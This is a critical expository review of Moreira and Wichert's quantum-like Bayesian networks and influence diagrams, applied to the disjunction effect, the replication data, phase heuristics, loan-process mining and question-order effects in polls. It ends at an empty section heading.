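# Catarina Moreira's quantum-like influence diagrams and models of decision under uncertainty

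## The choices that classical probability does not fit, and the quantum answer to them

Quantum cognition is a branch of mathematical psychology that uses the probability rules of quantum theory to describe how people judge and choose. Catarina Moreira, a computer scientist, and Andreas Wichert, of the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, have published on it together since 2014. They start from two standard tools of artificial intelligence. The Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities and how they depend on one another, and the influence diagram adds a decision and its payoffs. They replace the probabilities in both with complex numbers, the "amplitudes" of quantum theory. They hope to describe choices that the ordinary versions get wrong. For example, some people would take a bet if they knew they had won the last one, and would also take it if they knew they had lost, but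 turn it down when they don't know which.

Moreira defended her doctorate on these networks at the University of Lisbon in December 2017. She taught at the University of Leicester's business school from 2017 to 2019, then joined Queensland University of Technology, whose staff page lists her as an adjunct associate professor. According to Técnico, her old engineering school, she was working at the University of Technology Sydney when the non-profit Women in AI honoured her in the quantum category of its Asia-Pacific awards.

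### Two experiments from 1992

Leonard Savage made the sure-thing principle an axiom of rational choice in 1954. Under this principle, someone who would prefer A to B if an event happened, and also if it did not, should prefer A to B without knowing whether it happened. Pisano and Sozzo (2020), in *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, quote the story behind it, in which a businessman would buy a property if the Democrats won the next election, finds he would also buy it if the Republicans won, and concludes that he should buy now.

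The law of total probability concerns averages, where Savage's principle concerns preferences. The probability of an event is the average of its conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each condition is. For a player in a two-person game:

Pr(I defect) = Pr(other defects) × Pr(I defect | other defects) + Pr(other cooperates) × Pr(I defect | other cooperates)

*Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) shows that the law of total probability follows from a few basic assumptions. The event "I defect" divides into two exclusive cases, one where the other player defects and one where the other player cooperates. The probabilities of exclusive cases add, and the definition of conditional probability completes the derivation. Quantum probability gives up the assumption that the event divides this way. The law matters for the experiments because it makes the overall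 probability of defecting an average of the probabilities in the two cases, so it can never fall outside their range.

The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners who cannot communicate each choose to betray the other (defect) or stay silent (cooperate). Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, had people play a series of one-shot games, each supposedly against a different student. When players knew that the other had defected, they defected 97% of the time. When they knew that the other had cooperated, they still defected 84% of the time. When they did not know the other's choice, they defected 63% of the time. Averaging the first two rates gives 90.5% if the other's two choices are equally likely, and at least 84% whatever their probabilities.

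The companion experiment used a gamble with an equal chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, asked people to imagine that they had just played it once and to say whether they would play again. Of 98 people who answered all three versions, days apart, 69% would play again after a win, 59% after a loss and 36% when they did not know the result. When separate groups of 71 each answered one version, the figures were 69%, 57% and 38%. Moreira and Wichert use the averages from the two designs, which are 69%, 58% and 37%.

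Tversky and Shafir named this pattern the disjunction effect and explained it psychologically. A person who has won has a good reason to play again, and a person who has lost has a different good reason, but a person who does not know the outcome lacks a clear reason and is reluctant to think through both possibilities. Guessing out of confusion could also lower defection from 90% towards 63%, but it cannot explain the gamblers' choices. Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang (2006), in *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects*, point out that guessing pulls a rate only towards 50%, and the gamblers' rate fell well below that.

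### The replications

The original figures are the most striking in the literature. Moreira and Wichert (2016), in *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making*, collected later results for both tasks. The Prisoner's Dilemma results came from Croson, from Li and Taplin, from Busemeyer's group, and from Hristova and Grinberg. The gamble results came from Kühberger and colleagues and from Lambdin and Burdsal. A newer Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026), belongs with them. In the table, the known conditions are "other defected" and "other cooperated" for the dilemma, and "won" and "lost" for the gamble.

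| Experiment | Known: defected / won | Known: cooperated / lost | Unknown | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, % defecting** | | | | |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 97 | 84 | 63 | 90.5 |
| Croson, 1999 | 67 | 32 | 30 | 49.5 |
| Li and Taplin, 2002 (mean of seven games) | 82 | 77 | 72 | 79.5 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues, 2006 | 91 | 84 | 66 | 87.5 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, 2008 | 97 | 93 | 88 | 95 |
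| *Accounting the Role of Prosociality*, 2026 | 80.1 | 69.9 | 64.1 | 75 |
| **Two-stage gamble, % playing again** | | | | |
| Tversky and Shafir, 1992 | 69 | 58 | 37 | 63.5 |
| Kühberger and colleagues, 2001 | 72 | 47 | 48 | 59.5 |
| Lambdin and Burdsal, 2007 | 63 | 45 | 41 | 54 |

In later Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, the effect usually appears but is smaller. The defection rate when the opponent's move was unknown was 21 points below the lower of the two known-move rates in 1992, but only 2 points below it in Croson's data. Li and Taplin's mean combines seven games with mixed results. Moreira and Wichert (2018) list all seven in *Introducing Quantum-Like Influence Diagrams for Violations of the Sure Thing Principle*. The unknown-move rate is below both known-move rates in four games, equals the lower one in another, and lies between them in the remaining two. Busemeyer and colleagues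 came closest to replicating the effect at full strength, with 88 participants at Indiana University who knew they were playing against computer agents.

The 2026 experiment had 72 students play 50 rounds in each condition and found a small but statistically clear gap of about 6 points. The researchers explained the gap without quantum theory, by fitting a drift diffusion model to choices and response times together. In this model, a person starts with some lean and accumulates noisy evidence until it crosses a threshold. Not knowing the other's move weakened the pull towards defecting. Players who didn't know also had a more cooperative starting lean than those who knew the other had defected, but the same lean as those who knew the other had cooperated.

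The gamble result has replicated less well. Kühberger and colleagues found no significant effect with the original stakes, with smaller stakes, with the same people answering all three versions, or with real money. Ziano and colleagues tried again in 2021. FORRT's replication atlas, on its page for *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, records their outcome as mixed, since they reproduced a related result about paying for information but not the gamble result.

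The largest study of the gamble, *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* (Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos, 2020), suggests why results have been so uneven. It tested 1,119 people online and varied the order of the questions. Among the more risk-averse participants, those who were asked about the known outcomes first showed the disjunction effect. Those who were asked about the unknown outcome first showed the opposite, playing more often when they did not know the outcome. Less risk-averse participants showed neither effect. An experiment that mixes the orders or recruits less risk-averse people could therefore easily find no effect.

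### Which rule do the choices break?

Moreira and Wichert, like many others in this literature, treat the disjunction effect as a violation of both the sure-thing principle and the law of total probability. These are different claims, and the second is doubtful.

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, give a counterexample. Suppose half of a population would gamble again only after a known win, and the other half only after a known loss. Then 50% gamble again when they know they won, 50% when they know they lost, and 0% when they don't know the outcome. This disjunction effect is large, but nobody has violated Savage's principle, because nobody would play in both known cases. The law of total probability also holds, because it relates probabilities within a single distribution, and telling people the outcome changes the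 situation and therefore the distribution. Among people who have not heard the result, the choice cannot depend on it, so the law holds trivially.

They also derive a test of the sure-thing principle for group data. If 69% play after a win and 57% after a loss, at least 69 + 57 − 100 = 26% must be willing to play in both cases, and by Savage's principle those people should also play when they don't know the outcome. The observed 38% is above that minimum, so the group averages for the gamble don't contradict the principle, although 30 of the 98 people who answered all three versions did. For the 1992 Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimum is 97 + 84 − 100 = 81%, but the observed rate was 63%. The 2006 replication is also below its minimum, with 66% against 75%, but Li and Taplin's averages do not fall below theirs. The dilemma, in its stronger replications, is therefore evidence against the sure-thing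 principle, provided that choices express fixed preferences. Broekaert and colleagues doubt that they do. They treat each answer as a random draw from an underlying tendency, in which case one inconsistent set of answers proves little about the person who gave it.

The law of total probability can still hold if its conditions are read as what the player expects the other player to do, rather than what the other player did. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, argue that the usual calculation makes a strong assumption, that every player who does not know the other's move is nonetheless certain of it. Without that assumption, the conflict disappears. Suppose 10% of players feel sure the other will defect and, like players told so, defect 97% of the time. Another 10% feel sure the other will cooperate and, like players told so, defect 84%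 of the time. If the remaining 80% are unsure and defect 56% of the time, ordinary averaging gives an overall rate of 63%. Nasu and Maruyama prove that a model of this kind can match any three rates strictly between zero and one. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) likewise finds that both quantum models and non-Bayesian classical ones can produce the effect.

A quantum model could still be right, but reproducing 97, 84 and 63 is no evidence for it. To be worth adopting, it has to use fewer adjustable numbers or predict something new.

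### Expected utility and the influence diagram

Probabilities alone do not pick an action. The standard rule multiplies the payoff of each outcome by its probability, adds up, and takes the action with the highest total, its expected utility. In one of Shafir and Tversky's games a defector earned 30 points if the other defected and 85 if the other cooperated; a cooperator earned 25 and 75. At even odds:

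EU(defect) = 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 85 = 57.5

EU(cooperate) = 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 75 = 50

If the other player defects with probability p, defecting earns on average 10 − 5p points more than cooperating, which is at least 5 whatever the value of p. With these payoffs, cooperating can be the better choice only if the odds of the other player's move depend on one's own. Shafir and Tversky suggested that some players half-feel that a like-minded opponent will do whatever they do, which they called quasi-magical thinking. Cooperating becomes the better bet once a player puts the chance of a matching move above 4/7, or about 57%.

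Howard and Matheson introduced the influence diagram in 1984 as a compact way to draw and solve such problems. It contains a Bayesian network, whose circles stand for uncertain quantities. Each circle carries a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of the circles that point to it, and multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. A rectangle stands for the decision and a diamond for the utility. For the Prisoner's Dilemma one circle is enough: the other player's move, with a table of 0.5 and 0.5. Arrows run from the circle and from the rectangle to the diamond, which holds the four payoffs. To solve the diagram, one computes for each action a

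EU(a) = Σ Pr(x | a) × U(x, a)

summing over every state x that the player cannot observe, and picks the larger result. An extra arrow from the circle to the rectangle represents a player who learns the other's move before choosing. The comparison is then 30 against 25, or 85 against 75.

The answer is to defect in all three conditions. This describes Shafir and Tversky's players tolerably well when they knew the other player's move, but poorly when they didn't, since 37% then cooperated.

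### Adding amplitudes before squaring

An amplitude is a complex number, which one can picture as an arrow with a length and an angle, called its phase. Born's rule, from quantum physics, turns an amplitude into a probability by squaring its length, so an amplitude of length 0.5 gives a probability of 0.25.

The phase makes no difference until there are two ways of reaching the same result. A player might defect while thinking that the other will defect, or defect while thinking that the other will cooperate. Classical probability squares first and adds afterwards. Quantum probability adds the two arrows and squares the total. For lengths a and b with an angle θ between them, that gives

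a² + b² + 2ab cos θ

The first two terms are the classical sum, and the last is the interference term. If a = b = 0.5, the classical probability is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With amplitudes, it is 0.5 + 0.5 cos θ, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0.25 when they are 120 degrees apart, and 0 when they point in opposite directions. At a right angle (π/2), the cosine is zero and the result equals the classical one. To get from 90.5% to 63% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the interference term must be −0.275, before any rescaling to make the probabilities of defecting and cooperating add up to one.

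The difficulty is setting θ. *Quantum Phase Stability in Human Cognition* notes that the measured probability of a decision does not determine its phase. An experimenter can work out the arrow's length from how often people defect, but not its direction. Moreira and Wichert complained in 2016 that most earlier quantum models of these experiments had set such parameters from the result they were meant to explain.

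Jerome Busemeyer and Peter Bruza make the general case for quantum probability as a theory of judgement in their 2012 book *Quantum Models of Cognition and Decision*. On their view, an undecided person is in a superposition, a state with some potential for each answer, rather than holding a definite opinion that a question reveals. Answering changes that state, so an earlier question can alter the answer to a later one. Busemeyer and Bruza borrow only the mathematics of quantum physics and do not claim that neurons exploit quantum effects or that the brain is a quantum computer. The justification is empirical, as *Open Systems, Quantum Probability, and Logic for Quantum-like Modeling* acknowledges when it compares the move to the origins of quantum physics, which physicists developed because the classical theory did not fit their data on radiation.

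Moreira and Wichert accept that programme, but they dispute parts of how others have carried it out and question whether some of its best-known models need quantum theory. Bruza was at first on the other side of this argument, but by 2020 he was publishing with them on a revised version of their networks and a proposed quantum-like architecture for decision-making.

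## Networks of amplitudes and the choice of the interference parameter, 2014 to 2020

In 1995, Robert Tucci proposed putting amplitudes into the tables of a Bayesian network. He gave no way to choose their phases, so each classical network had infinitely many quantum versions. Moreira and Wichert (2014) applied the idea to modelling human decisions in *Interference Effects in Quantum Belief Networks*. Much of their work over the next six years went into finding a rule for choosing the phases.

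### How the network works

A quantum-like Bayesian network has the same circles and arrows as a classical one. Each entry in its tables is an amplitude whose length is the square root of the classical probability. Multiplying the entries for one complete state of affairs gives its joint amplitude:

ψ(x₁, …, xₙ) = ψ(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × ψ(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Squaring the length of that product gives back the classical joint probability, so nothing has changed yet. The change comes when some quantity y is unobserved. The network then adds the joint amplitudes for all the values of y before squaring, which gives

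Pr(x) = α [ Σᵢ Pr(x, yᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ √Pr(x, yᵢ) √Pr(x, yⱼ) cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) ]

The first sum is the classical one. The second contains an interference term for each pair of values of y. The bracketed scores for "x" and "not x" rarely add up to one, so the factor α divides each by their total.

In the 1992 Prisoner's Dilemma, at even odds, the joint probabilities are 0.485 (both defect), 0.42 (only the player defects), 0.015 (only the other defects) and 0.08 (both cooperate). There is one unobserved quantity with two values, so there is one phase difference θ, and the scores are

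defect: 0.905 + 0.9027 cos θ

cooperate: 0.095 + 0.0693 cos θ

| Phase θ | Score, defect | Score, cooperate | Probability of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.808 | 0.164 | 92% |
| π/2 (classical) | 0.905 | 0.095 | 90.5% |
| 2.6 | 0.132 | 0.036 | 79% |
| 2.8151 | 0.050 | 0.029 | 63% |
| 3.0 | 0.011 | 0.026 | 30% |
| π | 0.002 | 0.026 | 8% |

The network gives the observed 63% when θ = 2.8151. This match is not a prediction, because the network's one free phase, θ, was fitted to that number.

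The table also shows how sensitive the fit is to the phase. The phase hardly matters between 0 and π/2, and most of the change comes in the last half radian. Moreira and Wichert compared this sensitivity to deterministic chaos and thought it suggested how hard human decisions are to predict. A simpler explanation is that, at the fitted phase, the interference terms have cancelled 92% of the total score, and α multiplies the small remainder by almost 13.

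Adjusting the phase cannot make the network match every experimental result. In Croson's experiment, 30% of players defected without knowing the other player's move, but varying the phase over its full range changes the network's prediction only between 49.5% and 50.5%. Moreira and Wichert found no phase that fits, and they left Croson's experiment out of their main comparison because her players had guessed the other player's move instead of being told it.

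Choosing the phases is harder in larger networks, since N yes-or-no variables bring up to 2ᴺ phases. In 2014 Moreira and Wichert fitted a phase of 3.09 to the averaged results of the two-stage gamble, in which 42% played again. They then turned to a textbook network in which a burglary sets off an alarm and two neighbours, John and Mary, may call about it. They had no behavioural data for this network, so they searched for the phases that maximised the probabilities. With nothing observed, the chance of a burglary rose from the classical 2% to about 12%. Once the alarm was known to have rung, the other variables became independent of one another, the interference vanished, and the chance of a burglary was the classical 55%. They thought the quantum-like network represented the links between events more realistically, but they had no burglary data to test it against, and they left the choice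 of phases open.

In *The Relation Between Acausality and Interference in Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks* (2015), Moreira and Wichert first based the choice of interference parameter on Carl Jung's principle of synchronicity, which holds that events can be connected by meaning as well as by cause. They paired earthquakes with burglaries, because disasters raise crime, and John with Mary, because both are people. They gave each pair a phase of 0, π/4, 3π/4 or π, depending on which of its two events occurred. They end the paper by asking how anyone could validate such a rule without experimental data, and whether it was the right direction.

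### The case against the rival models

Moreira and Wichert criticized the rival quantum models for relying on parameters fitted after the fact, and argued in 2016 that these models could not scale to larger problems.

Busemeyer's dynamical model follows a decision through time. The player starts in a superposition of beliefs and actions. A matrix called the Hamiltonian, which encodes the payoffs, then drives that state according to Schrödinger's equation:

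final state = e^(−iHt) × initial state

The time t is usually π/2, which represents the roughly two seconds a decision takes. The matrix e^(−iHt) is unitary, so it keeps the total probability at one and the model needs no α. Moreira and Wichert object that someone has to build the Hamiltonian by hand for each problem, and that its size grows exponentially. For ten players with two actions each, it has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns.

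The second objection also applies to their own network, which has 2ᴺ phases. By their count, the dynamical model has far fewer parameters, roughly one per action and one more for cognitive dissonance. They also report that Busemeyer, Wang and Shiffrin had compared it with a classical model using the Bayes factor, which penalises flexibility, and that the comparison favoured the quantum model. Calling the dynamical model "merely explanatory" therefore seems too harsh.

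Andrei Khrennikov's quantum-like approach uses the same interference formula as the network and calculates the phase from the data. When the data require more interference than a cosine can produce, Khrennikov replaces the cosine with a hyperbolic cosine, which has no upper limit. The factor α was partly a way to avoid this.

The only rival model that counted as predictive was Vyacheslav Yukalov and Didier Sornette's, which fixes the interference at one quarter, subtracting it from the probability of one option and adding it to the other. For the 1992 Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, it predicts a defection rate of 90.5 − 25 = 65.5%, close to the observed 63%. For Hristova and Grinberg's version, it predicts 70%, but 88% of players defected. Moreira and Wichert concluded that the interference has to vary with the problem.

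### The similarity heuristic

Their replacement computes θ from the two known-move rates alone. For the 1992 dilemma it goes as follows.

1. Write each action as a pair of joint probabilities: defect = (0.485, 0.42), cooperate = (0.015, 0.08).
2. Draw the pairs as arrows from a common point and join their tips, which makes a triangle.
3. Measure its angles: C = 0.672 between the arrows, A = 2.382 at the tip of "cooperate" and B = 0.087 at the tip of "defect".
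4. Compute a similarity ratio, φ = (C − B)/A = 0.245. (This φ has nothing to do with the rotation angle of the projection model.)
5. If φ is below 0, set θ = π. If it is above 0.2, set θ = π − C/2. Otherwise set θ = π − C.

Here φ is above 0.2, so θ = 2.806 and the network gives 64%, against 63% observed.

Moreira and Wichert say that they took the thresholds, including 0.2, from the experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the gamble, which are also the experiments they test the rule on. In the most famous case, the 1992 dilemma, a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.2 would have put the experiment under the last branch and made the prediction 83%. The rule doesn't use the unknown-move rate of the experiment in hand, so it has the form of a prediction, but Moreira and Wichert had seen all the results when they wrote it.

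The rule also fixes the direction of the effect in advance. Moreira and Wichert reasoned that violations of the sure-thing principle lower the probability, so they kept the phase near π. In the three of Li and Taplin's games classed as showing no violation, the rule still predicts a drop, and its predictions are 5 to 8 points too low. It also has no input for the order of the questions. In Broekaert and colleagues' large study, that order determined whether risk-averse people showed the effect or its opposite.

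In all three experiments with the gamble, φ is negative, so the rule always sets θ to π and predicts the lowest value the network can produce. For Lambdin and Burdsal's data, the text of the 2016 paper gives this value as 45.9%, but the comparison table lists 40.9%, almost exactly the observed 41%. Correcting the table to 45.9% raises the rule's average error over the seven experiments from 6.3% to 8.0% of the observed rates, still about half the 16.5% error of Yukalov and Sornette's fixed quarter.

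The heuristic's average error on Li and Taplin's seven games, taken separately, was 6.4%, compared with 24.2% for the fixed value of one quarter. Plain classical averaging, which Moreira and Wichert did not include in the comparison, would have had an average error of 10.8%. A 2017 variant applied the networks to decisions about pictures of faces.

### Belief entropy

Huang, Yang and Jiang (2017), in *Uncertainty measurement with belief entropy on interference effect in Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, kept the network and dropped the angle. They compute a "belief distance" for each action from its two amplitudes, then put the distances d₁ and d₂ into an entropy formula, which measures uncertainty. In place of cos θ they use

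d₁ log₂ d₁ + d₂ log₂ d₂

This comes to −0.942 on the averaged Prisoner's Dilemma data, and the network gives 69% where the observed figure is 64%. They report an average error of 4.9% over five experiments, compared with 7.2% for the similarity heuristic.

Those five are a selection that includes three of Li and Taplin's seven games but leaves out Shafir and Tversky's original experiment, even though it is in the paper's own table of data. For that experiment, the formulas give a defection rate of 52%, but 63% of participants defected. For the 1992 gamble, they give 63%, almost the same as the classical figure, but 37% played. The formula for the cosine can also produce values outside the possible range of −1 to 1. For example, two distances near 0.37 would give −1.06.

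### Balance in place of normalisation

In *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, Wichert, Moreira and Bruza (2020) re-examined α. They argued that dividing classical probabilities by their total has a clear meaning, but that it is unclear what it means to do the same to interference terms, and that doing so produces the extreme sensitivity Moreira and Wichert had noticed in 2016.

Their law of balance gives each answer its own phase and requires the two interference terms to cancel. Whatever defecting loses, cooperating gains, and the probabilities add up to one without further help. (Yukalov and Sornette had imposed the same condition on their quarter.) For the 1992 dilemma it reads

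0.9027 cos θ = −0.0693 cos θ′

Since a cosine lies between -1 and 1, interference can change the probability by at most 0.0693 in either direction. The predicted probability of defection must therefore lie between 83.6% and 97.4%. Balance removes the sensitivity, but no phase can then yield the 63% that the networks were meant to explain.

A second law, the law of maximum uncertainty, determines which value in the permitted range to use. If the ranges for the two answers do not overlap, the value is the point closest to 50%, which for the 1992 dilemma is 83.6%. If they do overlap, as they do for the gamble, a "mirror principle" sets the probability of the more likely answer equal to the largest interference that the other answer allows. For the 1992 gamble this is 2√(0.155 × 0.21) = 0.361, which gives a prediction that 36% would play again, compared with the 37% who did.

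The table compares the methods, using the corrected figure for Lambdin and Burdsal. Entries are percentages of people defecting or playing again, except in the last row, which is in percentage points.

| Experiment | Observed | Classical average | Fixed quarter | Similarity heuristic | Balance and maximum uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: Shafir and Tversky | 63 | 90.5 | 65.5 | 64.1 | 84 |
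| Dilemma: Li and Taplin, mean | 72 | 79.5 | 54.5 | 71.2 | 59 |
| Dilemma: Busemeyer and colleagues | 66 | 87.5 | 62.5 | 80.0 | 76 |
| Dilemma: Hristova and Grinberg | 88 | 95 | 70 | 89.7 | 90 |
| Gamble: Tversky and Shafir | 37 | 63.5 | 38.5 | 36.4 | 36 |
| Gamble: Kühberger and colleagues | 48 | 59.5 | 34.5 | 40.2 | 39 |
| Gamble: Lambdin and Burdsal | 41 | 54 | 29 | 45.9 | 45 |
| Average miss | | 16.4 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 8.6 |

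Wichert and colleagues call the results of the last two methods similar. On the gamble they are, but on the dilemma the new laws miss by 10 points or more in three experiments out of four. To their credit, they have no thresholds tuned to the data, as the heuristic does. Still, a rule with nothing quantum in it, "take 16 points off the classical average", misses by only 7.5 points. (That 16 is tuned to these data too.)

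Averaging the results of the dilemma experiments before applying the laws can make the laws look more or less accurate. The laws predict 62% from the 2016 averages, which include Croson's data, and the observed figure is 64%. They predict 77% from the 2020 averages, which leave that data out, and the observed figure is 72%.

Oddly, a small change in the known rates can halve the mirror principle's prediction for the unknown condition. If 76% of people choose an option under each known condition, the ranges don't overlap and the predicted rate for the unknown condition is 52%. If the known rates are 74% instead, the ranges overlap and the prediction drops to 26%. The lower predictions don't match real data. In the first of Li and Taplin's games, the known rates were 73% and 67%, which gives a prediction of 30%, but 60% of the players defected in the unknown condition.

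In larger networks, balanced interference almost disappears. In the burglar-alarm network with its usual probabilities, it changes the probability that John calls once the alarm has rung from 0.9 to 0.899992. Wichert and colleagues suggest that interference may fade as decisions become more complex, but they had no data on complex decisions to test this.

### Are the networks better than classical ones?

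In 2018 Moreira and Wichert asked whether quantum-like networks are more powerful than classical ones. According to Wichert and colleagues' summary, they concluded that a classical network can reproduce the disjunction effect only with additional variables, and therefore more parameters.

How much this matters depends on which variables one allows. A classical network can reproduce the 1992 dilemma with three numbers (97, 84 and 63) if it has a node for what the player knows, with the values "the other defected", "the other cooperated" and "not told". The quantum-like network also needs three numbers, which are 97, 84 and a phase of 2.8151. The heuristics are important because a rule that reliably supplied the phase would leave the quantum-like network with only two numbers to fit.

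Moreira, Haven and colleagues (2018), in *Process mining with real world financial loan applications*, applied the networks to a much larger case, a Dutch bank's log of 262,200 events from 13,087 loan applications. They built a network of the bank's tasks, merging duplicates, dropping rare transitions and cutting loops, and trained it on the full log to get reference probabilities. They then deleted 70% of the data at random, retrained the network on the rest, and computed the probability of each task both classically and with interference. The classical probabilities differed from the reference by 22.85 percentage points on average, and the quantum-like ones by 5.90. The quantum-like network did worse than the classical one on three of the 17 tasks and tied on one.

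The heuristic used for the games did not carry over, so Moreira and colleagues wrote a new function with four fixed phases. They set its thresholds after a preliminary analysis of the data.

A more serious problem is what they took as the truth. The paper also gives how often each event occurs in the log. Six of the tasks are changes in an application's status, which happen at most once per application, so dividing each count by 13,087, the number of applications, gives the share that reached each status.

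| Status | Share in the log, % | Full-data network ("truth"), % | Classical, 70% deleted, % | Quantum-like, 70% deleted, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-accepted | 56.3 | 6.7 | 33.0 | 7.9 |
| Accepted | 39.1 | 4.7 | 31.5 | 2.9 |
| Finalised | 38.3 | 4.6 | 17.9 | 2.9 |
| Approved | 17.2 | 3.1 | 16.7 | 1.1 |
| Declined | 58.3 | 57.1 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Cancelled | 21.4 | 39.1 | 12.6 | 7.5 |

The bank approved 2,246 applications, or 17%, but the full-data network gives approval a probability of 3%. The published errors measure the distance from this inaccurate network rather than from the log. Compared with the log itself, the classical network is off by an average of 11 percentage points on these six tasks, and the quantum-like network by 26.

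## Do order effects need quantum theory? The 2017 argument

In 2017 Moreira and Wichert examined the projection model, which psychologists use to explain why people's answers to two questions can depend on which is asked first. They argued that the model doesn't need quantum theory because its phases, unlike those in their own networks, have no effect.

### Moore's polls

In September 1997 Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half heard the question about Clinton first, and half heard the one about Gore first. Clinton's rating was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second. Gore's was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. The gap between them was therefore 18 points when each was asked about first, and 3 points when each was asked about second. David Moore, who reported the poll in 2002, called this a consistency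 effect. He found three other patterns in Gallup's data.

| Questions | Pattern | First person or group: asked first → second, % | Second person or group: asked first → second, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are Clinton / Gore honest? | Consistency | 50 → 57 | 68 → 60 |
| Are Newt Gingrich / Bob Dole honest? | Contrast | 41 → 33 | 60 → 64 |
| Do many whites dislike blacks / many blacks dislike whites? | Additive | 41 → 53 | 46 → 56 |
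| Should Pete Rose / Joe Jackson be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? | Subtractive | 64 → 52 | 45 → 33 |

Moreira and Wichert (2017), in *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?*, print the same percentages but attach the second answers to the wrong questions. Their table gives 57% as Gore's rating after the Clinton question, but it is Clinton's rating after the Gore question. Wang and Busemeyer (2013) give the correct labels in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*.

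Order effects are hard to explain with classical probability because "yes to both" is the same event whichever question comes first. A Bayesian can add an event, "the Clinton question came first", and let every probability depend on it. Wang and Busemeyer point out that such a model can describe any order effect but doesn't predict a particular one.

### How the projection model works

In its simplest form, the model represents a person's beliefs as an arrow of length one on a flat surface. Question A has two axes at right angles, one for "yes" and one for "no". Question B has its own pair, rotated from A's by an angle φ. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis. After the person answers, the arrow lies along the chosen axis, again with length one.

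Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to A when it comes first, and θ the phase difference between their amplitudes. Then

Pr(yes to B, asked first) = s₀ cos²φ + s₁ sin²φ + sin 2φ √(s₀s₁) cos θ

Once the person has answered A, the arrow lies on one of A's axes. From "yes to A" the chance of "yes to B" is cos²φ, and from "no to A" it is sin²φ, so

Pr(yes to B, after A) = s₀ cos²φ + s₁ sin²φ

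The cross term has gone, and the difference between the two lines is the order effect. In the other direction, the calculation starts from the answer to B:

Pr(yes to A, after B) = Pr(yes to B, asked first) × cos²φ + Pr(no to B, asked first) × sin²φ

Wang and Busemeyer's illustration sets s₀ = 0.7, φ = 45 degrees and θ = 0. Clinton (question A) gets 70% and Gore gets 96% when asked about first, but both get 50% when asked about second. This is a consistency effect, much larger than the one actually observed.

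### The argument, and a check on the phases

Moreira and Wichert noted that the formula for B after A contains no θ. They also varied the parameters in the formula for A after B, and concluded from both that interference plays no role in the model. They then rebuilt the model with real numbers in place of complex ones, called the result a classical projection model, and fitted both versions to Moore's polls, with identical results. They added that if phases did matter, the quantum version would be worse, because it would have as many extra phases to fit as their own networks do.

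Moreira and Wichert applied Occam's razor, the rule that the simpler of two adequate explanations is preferable. They argued that someone who only wants to predict order effects should use the real-number model, but that wanting a general theory of judgement, one that also covers the Prisoner's Dilemma, is a reason to use the quantum model. They regarded order effects as an exception and still held that phases matter in their networks.

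The claim about the phases is wrong as stated. Multiplying out the formula for A after B leaves the term

½ sin 4φ √(s₀s₁) cos θ

For Clinton's rating, Moreira and Wichert used s₀ = 0.5 and φ = 0.7133, and listed θ as free to take any value from 0 to 2π. With these values, the predicted rating when the Clinton question is asked second is 57% at θ = 0, 50% at π/2 and 43% at π. Only the 57% matches the poll. Testing the formula at φ = π/4, the angle in the textbook example, seems to have misled them, because sin 4φ is zero there. Even at that angle, the phase changes the prediction for the question asked first. In Wang and Busemeyer's illustration, Gore's 96% would drop to 50% at θ = π/2 and to 4% at θ = π.

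The weaker claim still holds. A phase of 0 gives a plus sign and a phase of π gives a minus sign, so real numbers can reproduce the fit.

The fits are poor evidence for either version. The standard model uses one arrow and one φ for both orders, but Moreira and Wichert chose a new φ for each row of their table. For the Clinton and Gore questions, they used 0.7133 for one order and 2.6516 for the other. Even so, the fits missed in three of the eight rows, by as much as 12 points. In the racial hostility poll, they paired 41% with 46%, which are the answers to two different questions when each was asked first, and 53% with 56%, which are the answers when each was asked second.

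With a single shared φ, the flat model cannot fit the Clinton and Gore poll. Half of the respondents said yes to Clinton when his question came first, so the model predicts that Gore's rating afterwards will be 0.5 cos²φ + 0.5 sin²φ, which is 50% for every angle and phase, but the observed figure was 60%.

In *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015) found the same weakness in the flat model, which failed on 65 of 72 data sets. In this model, the chance of following a "yes" with a "yes", or a "no" with a "no", is cos²φ in both orders, so four measurable percentages should be equal. In Wang and Busemeyer's data for Clinton and Gore, they are 92% and 62% when the Clinton question came first, and 74% and 89% when the Gore question did. The seven data sets that passed showed no order effect, so they did not need a quantum model.

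Wang and Busemeyer had always allowed for versions with more dimensions, in which a plane or a larger space represents each answer, and the test does not apply to these. But Boyer-Kassem and colleagues complain that papers often don't specify how many dimensions the model needs for a given set of data. The 2017 comparison was therefore between two versions of what Moreira and Wichert's opponents also regarded as a toy model.

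### What makes the model quantum?

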